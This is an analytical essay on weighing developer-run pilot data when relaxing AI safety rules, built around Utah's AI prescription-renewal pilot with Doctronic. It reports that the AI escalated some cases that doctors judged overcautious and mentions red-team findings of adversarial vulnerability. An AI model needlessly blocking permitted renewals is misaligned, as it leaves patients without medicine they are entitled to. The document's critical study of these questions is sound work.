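# Weighing Developer-Run Pilot Data as Evidence for Relaxing AI Safety Requirements

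## What pilot data must show before a safety rule is relaxed

A pilot is a limited, time-bound deployment of a product to real users, which its developer runs to gather evidence about the product. Developers of AI systems run pilots for ordinary commercial reasons, but increasingly they also take the results to a regulator and ask for regulatory relief, which means loosening a rule for them. They argue that they no longer need the rule, or need less of it, because they have operated their system for a while, under supervision or a temporary permission, and have seen little or none of the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

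Suppose a company's software renews prescriptions in a state where a doctor must approve each renewal. The company runs 250 renewals with a doctor checking every one, nobody is harmed, and the company asks to drop the check. Those renewals are evidence, but how much they prove depends on who the patients were, what the doctors were checking for, whether the company left out other renewals, and how rare the harm is that the doctor's approval was meant to prevent.

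Some governments have invited such requests. In its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked businesses and the public to name federal rules that hinder AI. It reasoned that most of these rules predate modern AI and assume a human operator. For instance, they require continuous human supervision or a form of testing suited to products that never change after sale. OSTP suggested waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes and time-limited experimental authorities where a rule's purpose could be met without the requirement. It added that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI. The official case for relief is therefore that another arrangement can meet the same safety objective. This is a factual claim about each rule, and developers offer pilots as proof of it.

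### Kinds of relief, and who has to prove what

A temporary waiver suspends a rule for one developer for a fixed period, usually with conditions. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which the legislature amended in 2026, a company can sign an agreement with the state's AI office that lets it use a system that a law would otherwise block. The agreement lasts at most 12 months. The office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time, and may end it at any time for any reason. The applicant bears the burden of proof and "shall demonstrate" that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan for monitoring risks, and a test of suitably limited size. The central requirement is soft, because the applicant need only show potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the identified risks. A company could plausibly do that with a good argument and no data.

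An exemption releases someone from a named rule, and the test for granting one can be much harder to meet. In its *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, the US Federal Aviation Administration asks petitioners to explain why an exemption would not adversely affect safety, or how it would provide a level of safety at least equal to the rule's. They must also explain how the public would benefit. As in Utah, the applicant bears the burden of proof, but there is far more to prove. To show equal safety, a petitioner has to know how much harm occurs under the existing rule and then show that the new arrangement causes no more, and a pilot that recorded no harm can provide at most the second of these.

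US federal law also places the burden of proof on the party who wants the change. In the National Archives' text, the *Administrative Procedure Act* assigns it to the proponent of a rule or order unless a statute provides otherwise. But that provision governs formal hearings, and a company negotiating a waiver is seldom in one, so the criteria of the particular programme matter more.

Under enforcement discretion, a rule still applies but the regulator chooses not to enforce it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes such a scheme in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. A manufacturer may ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including the one for authorisation before marketing. The initial request need not contain safety evidence. The FDA then asks selected manufacturers for more information, including data to support "a reasonable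 expectation that the device could provide patient benefit", and expects a full marketing submission later.

The manufacturer still formally has to persuade the agency, but in practice much of the burden shifts to anyone who thinks the agency has made a mistake, and that person may have no way to challenge the decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about whether the FDA had to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can override that presumption by writing enforcement standards into the statute.

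Reduced human review keeps a human check but makes it less strict. A doctor might approve every case beforehand, then review every case afterwards, then review only a sample, much as physician review decreases in phases in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The wording of the agreement can determine who bears the burden of proof. The developer bears it if the agreement sets a pass mark, meaning a numerical result the developer must reach before oversight is reduced. But if oversight falls automatically after a certain number of cases, the regulator must find a reason to intervene.

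A developer may ask to run fewer or cheaper tests before releasing a new version because the last version did well, or because the developer's own results suggest that the risk is low. The developer has to justify skipping tests that a law requires, but no outsider has to approve changes to a testing policy that the developer wrote itself. Critics then have to make the case against the change, normally without seeing the data.

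### Four questions to ask of any pilot

Whatever legal form the relaxation takes, a regulator can ask whether the pilot's users and sites resemble future ones, whether the developer measured harm or a proxy for it, whether the developer reported everything, and whether the pilot was large enough to detect a rare harm.

Early sites are seldom typical. Even without a bad motive, a developer looking for its first clinics will naturally choose keen ones with tidy records and straightforward patients. This creates site selection bias, which researchers have measured in home-energy trials. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, found the same weakness in experiments that governments run on their own laws. For example, only the University of Groningen wanted to join a Dutch scheme that let universities treat doctoral candidates as scholarship students instead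 of employees. A minister could learn little from Groningen's results about the universities that stayed away. Ranchordás reports similar criticism that firms in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator supervises a product's trial and often relaxes some rules for its duration, do not represent their sector.

In the prescription example, the obvious statistic to report is the agreement rate, the share of the software's decisions that a doctor endorses. It is quick and inexpensive to collect, but it is a surrogate measure for the outcome people care about, which is whether patients come to harm. If the doctor and the software rely on the same out-of-date medication list, they can agree and both be wrong. A doctor with 80 renewals in the queue may click "approve" without reading. And if a drug damages the kidneys over six months, a six-week pilot will look successful because it ends too early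 to detect the harm. Agreement still has some value as evidence, but the developer should provide some evidence that higher agreement goes with less patient harm.

Even a direct count of harm needs a comparison group observed over the same period. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of a change from the effects of other events. Ranchordás describes a 2012 Dutch experiment that deregulated dentists' prices across the whole country at once, leaving no control group, and that ended early under political pressure. An AI pilot that only compares this year's results with last year's also lacks a control group.

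Reporting bias arises when favourable results are more likely to be reported than unfavourable ones, and it can be large, as it was in antidepressant trials. A pilot report might omit results from a clinic that dropped out, a batch of cases that the developer reclassified as outside the system's scope, or an earlier pilot that went badly. The remedy is to decide how the pilot will be run and evaluated before it produces data. Ranchordás wants the evaluation criteria, the evaluator, the timing, the data collection methods and the grounds for stopping or extending an experiment fixed in advance.

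The regulator is not always neutral, because an agency that has publicly championed a pilot has its own reasons to favor the results. Ranchordás describes a 2019 review in which France's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, examined two decades of French legal experiments. The Council found badly constructed samples and contradictory objectives. It also found that authorities had extended measures before anyone had evaluated them, and that some had used an "experiment" to support a decision they had already made.

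### How many clean cases are enough

Size is the one matter on which simple arithmetic gives a fairly definite answer. Suppose each case carries the same small chance *p* of harm, and the outcome of one case has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single case passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases in a row do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest *p* that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5%:

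(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983, puts the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases with no harm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for any *n* above 30, though even at 20 it gives 15% against an exact figure of 14%. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. In the published series they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limits still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

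If the prescription company completes 250 renewals without harming a patient, its true harm rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, a company would see no harm in 250 renewals about one time in twenty, and a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would harm patients in 1,200 of them. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 renewals without harm.

All of this assumes that reviewers catch every harm. If they catch only a fraction *s* of harms, a clean record puts an upper limit on *s* × *p* instead of on *p*, so the limit on the true rate *p* rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*s* × *n*). If they catch half of all harms, for example, the limit doubles.

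| Cases with no recorded harm | 95% upper limit if reviewers catch every harm | 95% upper limit if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |

Few developers will know *s* offhand, but they could estimate it by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

The other assumption is that cases are independent, and it fits software poorly. A system that mishandles a particular drug interaction will tend to mishandle it whenever it comes up, and 1,250 renewals without that interaction provide no evidence of how the system handles it. Cases from one clinic also resemble each other. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per site and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50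 clinics, 25 cases at each and a ρ of 0.1, the 1,250 cases are equivalent to roughly 370 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.24% to about 0.8%. If the developer also updated the model halfway through, it is unclear how far the earlier cases apply to the new version.

The same arithmetic shows why unreported results matter so much. A system with a true harm rate of 1.2% has only a 5% chance of a clean run of 250, but a developer that ran ten such pilots would have about a 40% chance of at least one clean run to show the regulator. Deciding whether a single incident was related to the software also matters, because one harm among the 250 raises the upper limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

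Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out that 3/*n* is a worst case, not the most likely rate, and propose 2/(5*n*) as a better single estimate. For 250 clean cases, that gives 0.16%. In one of their examples, a hospital changed its sepsis treatment and then saw no preventable deaths among 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1 in 100. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 6%, so it cannot show an improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they interpret as a reduction in risk.

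They are right that a worst case is a poor best guess, but the sepsis example is less persuasive. If a hospital changed nothing and its rate of preventable deaths stayed at 1 in 100, it would still see none among 50 patients about 60% of the time, and the formula would show the same improvement. A regulator deciding whether to remove a safeguard should not risk that error.

A different criticism comes from Bayesian statistics, which combines new data with an explicit statement of prior beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all available background knowledge and being "candid" instead of "conservative", since a cautious upper bound can lead to worse decisions later. A regulator that treated the 1.2% upper bound as the expected harm rate in a cost-benefit calculation would reject some good systems. The paper also warns that different ways of expressing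 prior ignorance can give conflicting results. For 250 clean cases, two common ones give upper limits of about 1.2% and 0.8%.

Background knowledge should count, for instance if the same software has a long record in another state. But when that knowledge comes from the developer's earlier testing, anyone has to ask the same four questions about it before relying on it.

### Whether to accept the developer's own evidence

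Pilot data from the developer is often the only evidence available. The developer holds the system, the logs and the staff who understand both, and few regulators could reproduce any of that. Sometimes the rule forbids the use that would generate the data, so someone has to grant relief before anyone can learn whether relief was wise. Under the FDA's scheme for digital health devices, for example, manufacturers gather performance data while the agency holds back enforcement, and then use the data in their marketing submissions.

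Waiting also harms patients. At 50 renewals a week, a pilot would need more than eleven years to reach 30,000 cases. In the meantime, some patients who cannot get an appointment will run out of medicine, and nobody will record that as a harm caused by the rule.

The developer has the most to gain from a good result, and it typically chooses the sites, the outcome measure, the stopping date and what to publish. It can defend each choice on its own, but each can tilt the result in its favor. Ranchordás worries that calling something an experiment makes it falsely appear objective, and that worry is stronger when the experimenter is also the applicant. A regulator would probably do better to admit openly that it is taking a chance than to rely on a weak pilot that everyone treats as proof.

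The argument from access also supports less than developers tend to claim. It shows that the developer must supply the data, but not that the developer must pick the clinics, judge whether a patient came to harm, or carry out the analysis. The French Council of State wanted an inspectorate, an independent council, an expert body or something similar to do the evaluation, and nothing about AI prevents that.

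The argument from delay is harder to answer, and its strength depends on the type of harm. If the harm is fairly common and reversible, a few hundred honestly reported cases from representative sites may be enough. If it is rare and fatal, no pilot of a practical size will provide enough evidence, however scrupulous the developer. The case for relief then needs support beyond a clean record, such as an understanding of how the system fails, a human check that stays in place, or a grant small enough and easy enough to withdraw that a mistake would do little damage. The Utah Code provides for that last kind of grant, with short terms and a power to terminate at will. It also requires the AI office to audit participants regularly during an agreement. The protection offered by the power to terminate depends largely on whether those audits would find harms that the company had missed or omitted.

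## Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has made one of these short, revocable grants to Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for Utah residents, at first with a doctor approving each renewal and later without that approval. Though titled a draft, it is the version that the state's AI office, its Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

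### What Utah waived

Normally only a licensed clinician may authorise a renewal. The Division agreed not to take action against the AI's renewals as unlawful practice, and not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on one. It also agreed to count several telehealth duties as met, including documenting a patient's history and symptoms, provided the AI follows the workflow Doctronic proposed. Patients kept the right to sue.

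The AI can only renew an existing prescription, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It recommends renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and otherwise escalates the case to a doctor, who decides. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

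The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes. Many are among the safest medicines, such as folic acid and hay-fever tablets, and the proposal excludes controlled substances. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. A single harm rate for the whole list would average the vitamins with the blood thinners, and could look reassuring even if the rate for blood thinners were high.

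Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The reports also cover user complaints and include excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must report any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but the reporting terms don't require it to check on patients a few weeks after a renewal. It may therefore not learn of a patient who is hospitalized with a bleed and doesn't think to report it.

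Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can also demand fuller reports and a plan for fixing problems.

### Three phases and no pass mark

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians still review every decision, but only afterwards, so a patient may already be taking the drug when a physician notices a mistake. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and clinical outcomes.

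The proposal lists benchmarks for each phase. In phase one they are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that physicians agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human doctor, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The proposal sets no numerical threshold for any of these benchmarks, so an agreement rate of 91% can't be classed as a pass or a fail.

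Read literally, the proposal ends phase one after the 250th patient, whatever the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) later described a stricter arrangement, in which Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof back on the developer. But "consistent safety" has no numerical threshold either, and the officials' promise to modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met" is hard to interpret because the benchmarks have no values.

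Press accounts describe the phases differently again. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. With nine classes, that would mean 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as checking 10% of cases, which would be about 100 of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them. The plan may have changed after the signing, since the AI office's director can amend the proposal in writing, or the reporters may have misunderstood it.

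This difference changes what the pilot could prove. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals in every class, they would review 250 for anti-clotting drugs. Under the signed version, 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs. If requests came in evenly across the list, its five anti-clotting drugs would account for six or seven of those patients, and some drugs would probably not come up at all before the advance check ended.

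### The evidence Doctronic started with

Doctronic's proposal relied mainly on a study of 500 telehealth urgent-care visits. The AI and a board-certified clinician gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of those cases. Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded and run Doctronic, helped write the study.

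The result helped win the pilot, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. When the pilot began, a department spokesperson told Axios (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026) that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The study in the proposal was about urgent care, though a reader of that statement would naturally assume the AI had been tested on prescriptions like the ones it was about to renew.

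Urgent-care clinicians diagnose and treat new complaints, such as a sore throat, while a clinician renewing a prescription has to work out whether anything has changed since the patient was diagnosed and given a drug that suited them. An AI could be good at the first task and poor at the second, for instance if it rarely asked about kidney function. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) later drew a similar distinction in a memo on whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. It warned against treating emergency or urgent-care prescribing as equivalent to managing a long-term illness, where decisions depend much more on changes over time.

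The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, even though the two agreed on the diagnosis in only 81%. Perhaps the competing diagnoses called for much the same treatment, as they often do with coughs and rashes, or perhaps the study's standard for "aligned" was generous. In either case, the 99.2% figure is weaker evidence about clinical judgement than it appears.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complained that developers of such systems had relied on simulations, company-written preprints and internal comparisons from settings materially different from those in which the tools now operate. That fairly describes the urgent-care study. Still, modest evidence is enough to start a pilot in which a doctor approves every renewal before it takes effect. It would be a mistake to reuse the 99.2% figure when deciding whether to remove the doctor.

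### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

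Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. A rough estimate is possible from the planned size of phase one, which was meant to cover 250 patients and was still under way after seven months. If there were 250 cases, the AI recommended renewal in about 180, and physicians questioned about 16 of those. With a sample that small, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. The number of cases could be higher, because one patient can renew several drugs and the state could have kept the advance check in place beyond the 250th patient.

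The safety record from this period covers only renewals that a doctor approved. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. This clean record is evidence about the AI and a doctor working together, but the proposal is to remove the doctor. Even if the rule of three applied, 180 renewals without harm would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 1.7% for the supervised service, and would not put a limit on the rate without a doctor.

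In phase one, the agreement rate was about the only available measure of how the AI might do on its own, so it was reasonable to collect. If the AI kept the same record in phase three, a reviewing doctor would have wanted more information for 90 of every 1,000 renewals it issued. Doctors checking a 5–10% sample would see roughly five to nine of those 90, and only after the patients had received the drugs.

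Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the 90 are. Doctronic graded its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and according to the state's update, they ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These grades are more useful than the agreement rate alone, because a missing cholesterol test matters less than a missed bleed. But Doctronic supplied the analysis, which relied on reviews by its own physicians.

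Overcaution looks like the safer error, and state officials said they welcomed it in a new system. The 31% of escalations that doctors thought unnecessary come to about 9% of all cases. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more of them. That would help patients who wait for a doctor, but it would also weaken the existing evidence, because physicians endorsed 91% of the renewals a cautious AI recommended, and a less cautious one would recommend renewals in harder cases. Doctronic would need to measure the agreement rate again after the change.

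### Why a second review could only help

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure. In 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, either the first or a second physician thought renewal was appropriate.

The second physician saw a case only if the first had questioned it. This means the second review could turn an objection into an endorsement but could never do the reverse, since nobody took a second look at the renewals that the first physician had approved. If the first physician endorses a share *a* of cases and the second endorses a share *q* of the remainder, the combined rate is:

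*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

The combined rate can never be lower than *a*, however strict the second physician is. Here *a* is 0.91 and the combined rate is 0.97, so the second physicians overturned about two-thirds of the objections.

Suppose that two physicians reviewed every case independently and each objected to 9% of them. Both would endorse about 83% of the cases (0.91 × 0.91), and at least one would endorse about 99%. A company could truthfully report either number, though 99% sounds far better.

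The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, suggests that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, many of the objections would reflect ordinary differences of opinion between doctors, and some certainly do. But if the objections were random, a second physician who objects 9% of the time would have upheld only about 9% of them, and the second physicians upheld about a third. The most likely reason is that the questioned cases were more doubtful than the rest, although the second physicians may also have deferred to colleagues whose objections they had seen.

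The table compares the two situations. The right-hand column uses the reported finding that second physicians upheld a third of the objections, and assumes they would have objected to 9% of all cases if they had reviewed every case.

| What counts as agreement with the AI | If objections were pure noise | If second physicians uphold a third of objections |
|---|---|---|
| The first physician endorses the renewal | 91% | 91% |
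| At least one of two physicians endorses it | 99% | 97% |
| Both physicians endorse it | 83% | 85% |

The slides do not report how often physicians agree with each other, and the rate cannot be calculated from the published results because a second physician judged a case only when the first had objected. In those cases, the two agreed about a third of the time. To find the general rate, Doctronic would have to send a random sample of all cases to two physicians, without telling either what the AI or the other physician had decided. Reviewing a few hundred cases would take a small group of doctors perhaps a few days.

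The results included both the 91% and the 97%, so readers can see what the second review added. The danger is that people will repeat the higher figure alone, as they did with the 99.2%.

### Agreement is not the same as patients doing well

Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which is a bigger problem than how their verdicts were counted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memo lists what a pharmacy record can leave out, including recent kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis the patient does not mention, and a hospital note showing that another doctor stopped the drug. If the AI misses one of these, the physician may well miss it too, so missing information leaves physicians with fewer reasons to object.

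The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It wanted to know whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly denies refills, or does worse for some groups of patients. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence. Drug regulators have long had a similar problem with surrogate measures, which stand in for patient outcomes.

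The College also raised automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If reviewers have this bias, the 91% is too high. But physicians questioned about one in eleven of the AI's approvals and disagreed with nearly a third of its escalations, which is some evidence that they were paying attention. They might grow less careful after a few thousand cases, especially if most turned out to be fine.

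The Office has a serious reply to complaints about missing records: ordinary renewals are often no better informed. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests, giving each limited attention. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring full health records from Doctronic would hold it to a standard these other routes do not meet.

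Comparing the AI with an overworked clinic instead of an ideal doctor is reasonable, but the memo acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while a text conversation allows neither. The memo also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

More importantly, the pilot has no comparison group. Utah could have randomly assigned willing patients to the AI or to quick renewal by a clinician, then counted gaps in treatment, emergency visits and abnormal test results. A few hundred patients would be too few to reveal a rare fatal mistake, but might well be enough to show whether people went without their medicine less often, which is the main benefit Doctronic promises.

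That benefit could be large. Both Pavelle and the memo cite an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is linked to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. But these national estimates do not show that Doctronic has reduced the problem in Utah. In its three-month update, the Office said that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. Under that schedule, the state would loosen the physician check before it knew how much patients benefited.

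The memo also acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users". People who choose an AI renewal might be healthier and more comfortable with technology than average, or they might have no regular doctor and several untreated problems. These two groups would have very different harm rates, and an agreement rate would not reveal which group the pilot's users belonged to.

### The medical board's objections

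On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also rejected the premise that renewals are routine, arguing that each one is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Its chair, Alan Smith, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed.

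The state refused the next day. Its officials pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that practising specialists had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. They also criticised the board for writing its letter, signed by 11 of the 14 members, outside a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the pilot's agreement and escalation rates.

The officials defended the pilot by citing the full physician review. That was a good enough reason not to suspend phase one, since a suspension would have protected patients from very little and cut off the data. It was a weaker answer to the board, because the purpose of the later phases is to remove that review. The board would have had a stronger case if it had asked for a specific condition on phase two instead of an immediate halt.

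The flecainide case strengthens the board's complaint about being left out. Several Utah clinical experts vetted the drug list before launch and had some medicines removed, but flecainide stayed on. Members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards then publicly raised concerns about several drugs, and on 6 May the Office proposed removing flecainide. According to the state's slides, one drug has come off the list, which is consistent with Fierce Healthcare's later count of 191, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several drugs were removed, including one for irregular heartbeats.

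Doctors and pharmacists found the flecainide problem by reading the drug list, and the pilot's data played no visible part. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the pilot might have had one flecainide patient or none, so a problem would have taken a very long time to show up in the agreement rate. An agency that waits for pilot data to expose a danger may be ignoring expert review, which is cheaper and faster.

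In the same memo, the Office also proposed restrictions on renewing blood thinners. The AI should first ask about signs of bleeding and recent or planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if any answer is positive. The first renewal should last only 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. The memo includes conditions for steroids and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, as well.

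These restrictions fit poorly with the memo's main recommendation. The Office decided against requiring access to health records, partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it then asked for laboratory results before refills of several drugs still on the list. It finally recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record the reasons of those who decline. It worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, whom one estimate put at 22.1% of Utah adults. The concern is legitimate, but a strict rule for only the riskier drugs would have avoided most of that exclusion.

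### Liability and changes after approval

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot in a medical journal. According to TechTarget's summary, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an AI error injures a patient. The agreement does preserve patients' legal remedies. But when the Office read Doctronic's terms of service, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a limit on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It asked Doctronic to delete the statement and to stop applying the limit to renewals under the pilot. The slides list updated liability terms among the pilot's changes. Liability matters for evidence as well as fairness, because patients who believe they cannot sue have one less reason to report an injury.

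Mello also warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after approval without the scrutiny it received at the start. Doctronic's plans give some support to this concern. Besides tuning the AI to approve more renewals, Pavelle hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs once the system has proven safe. Mello is not against the whole idea, though. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she said that most of the drugs are low risk, and the state's slides list her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

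The state has had two kinds of outside testing. One was a red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to the status update, a third party ran the exercise and found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use. The Office concluded that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The Office is probably right about typical users, but a red-team exercise is meant to test what happens when users try to misuse the system. Someone will eventually lie to a public-facing AI to get a drug, and 250 ordinary renewals would provide almost no evidence of how it would respond.

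The second is an independent evaluation of the pilot that the state had already begun when it prepared its slides. The slides also list outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports. Both are stronger evidence than another month of Doctronic's own agreement rates, provided the evaluators can see patients' records and choose which cases to examine.

### The end of the first year

The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, but had to do so at least 30 days before the end. In early December there was no readily available public record of an extension, a move to phase two, or the outside evaluation's findings. In the last clear account, from Fierce Healthcare seven months after launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. If the agreement lapsed, Doctronic had to give the state a final report by late November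 covering any harm to users, complaints and legal action. Under the memo, findings from the pilot are to be public.

If fewer than 250 patients went through in seven months, the 1,000 patients of phase two would take more than two years at the same rate, which is longer than the one extension allows. The service might grow faster once patients no longer wait for a doctor. But a regulator in this position will face pressure to shorten the second phase or accept much less evidence than it planned for. That pressure would be easier to resist if the agreement contained a pass mark.

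### Later pilots in Utah

Utah approved similar projects before it had the results. One of them, Legion Health's AI, renews some psychiatric medications. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it cannot start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The first stage of physician auditing covers 250 requests, while Doctronic's covers 250 patients. Legion's audit is a slightly weaker test because someone who renews three drugs counts three times, and Pavelle says Doctronic's users often come back for a second or third prescription.

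In October 2026 the state added three more pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes what they cover: first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). The University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health also signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

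The pilots all reduce physician review as the AI completes more cases, and Utah has not yet published any evidence of what happens when they do. The state can argue that each pilot is a separate experiment with its own safeguards, so an acne service need not wait for results on blood-pressure pills. That is reasonable where the concern is the drugs themselves, but it does not address the method the pilots share.

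Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, and its AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions retrospectively up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state seems to have learned from the timing of Doctronic's pilot, which lost more than two of its 12 months before it had a patient because the period began when the parties signed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months on the day the service becomes available.

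Nolla's AI has the harder clinical task, since it chooses a first treatment instead of repeating another clinician's choice, but it is subject to less than half as many advance reviews as Doctronic's. The difference in the drugs may justify this. If doctors saw no harm in the first 500 patients, and would have noticed any, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6%. Most people would accept that risk of a bad rash from an acne cream, but not of a serious bleed from a blood thinner.

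## Accelerated drug approval and the proof owed afterwards

Utah's pilots are too recent to show what happens when a regulator gives permission first and waits for proof, but drug regulators have done this for decades. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better, but requires the company to then run a study to find out. Researchers have since tracked how often companies produced the proof, how late it came, and what the FDA did when the results were bad.

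### Selling first and proving later

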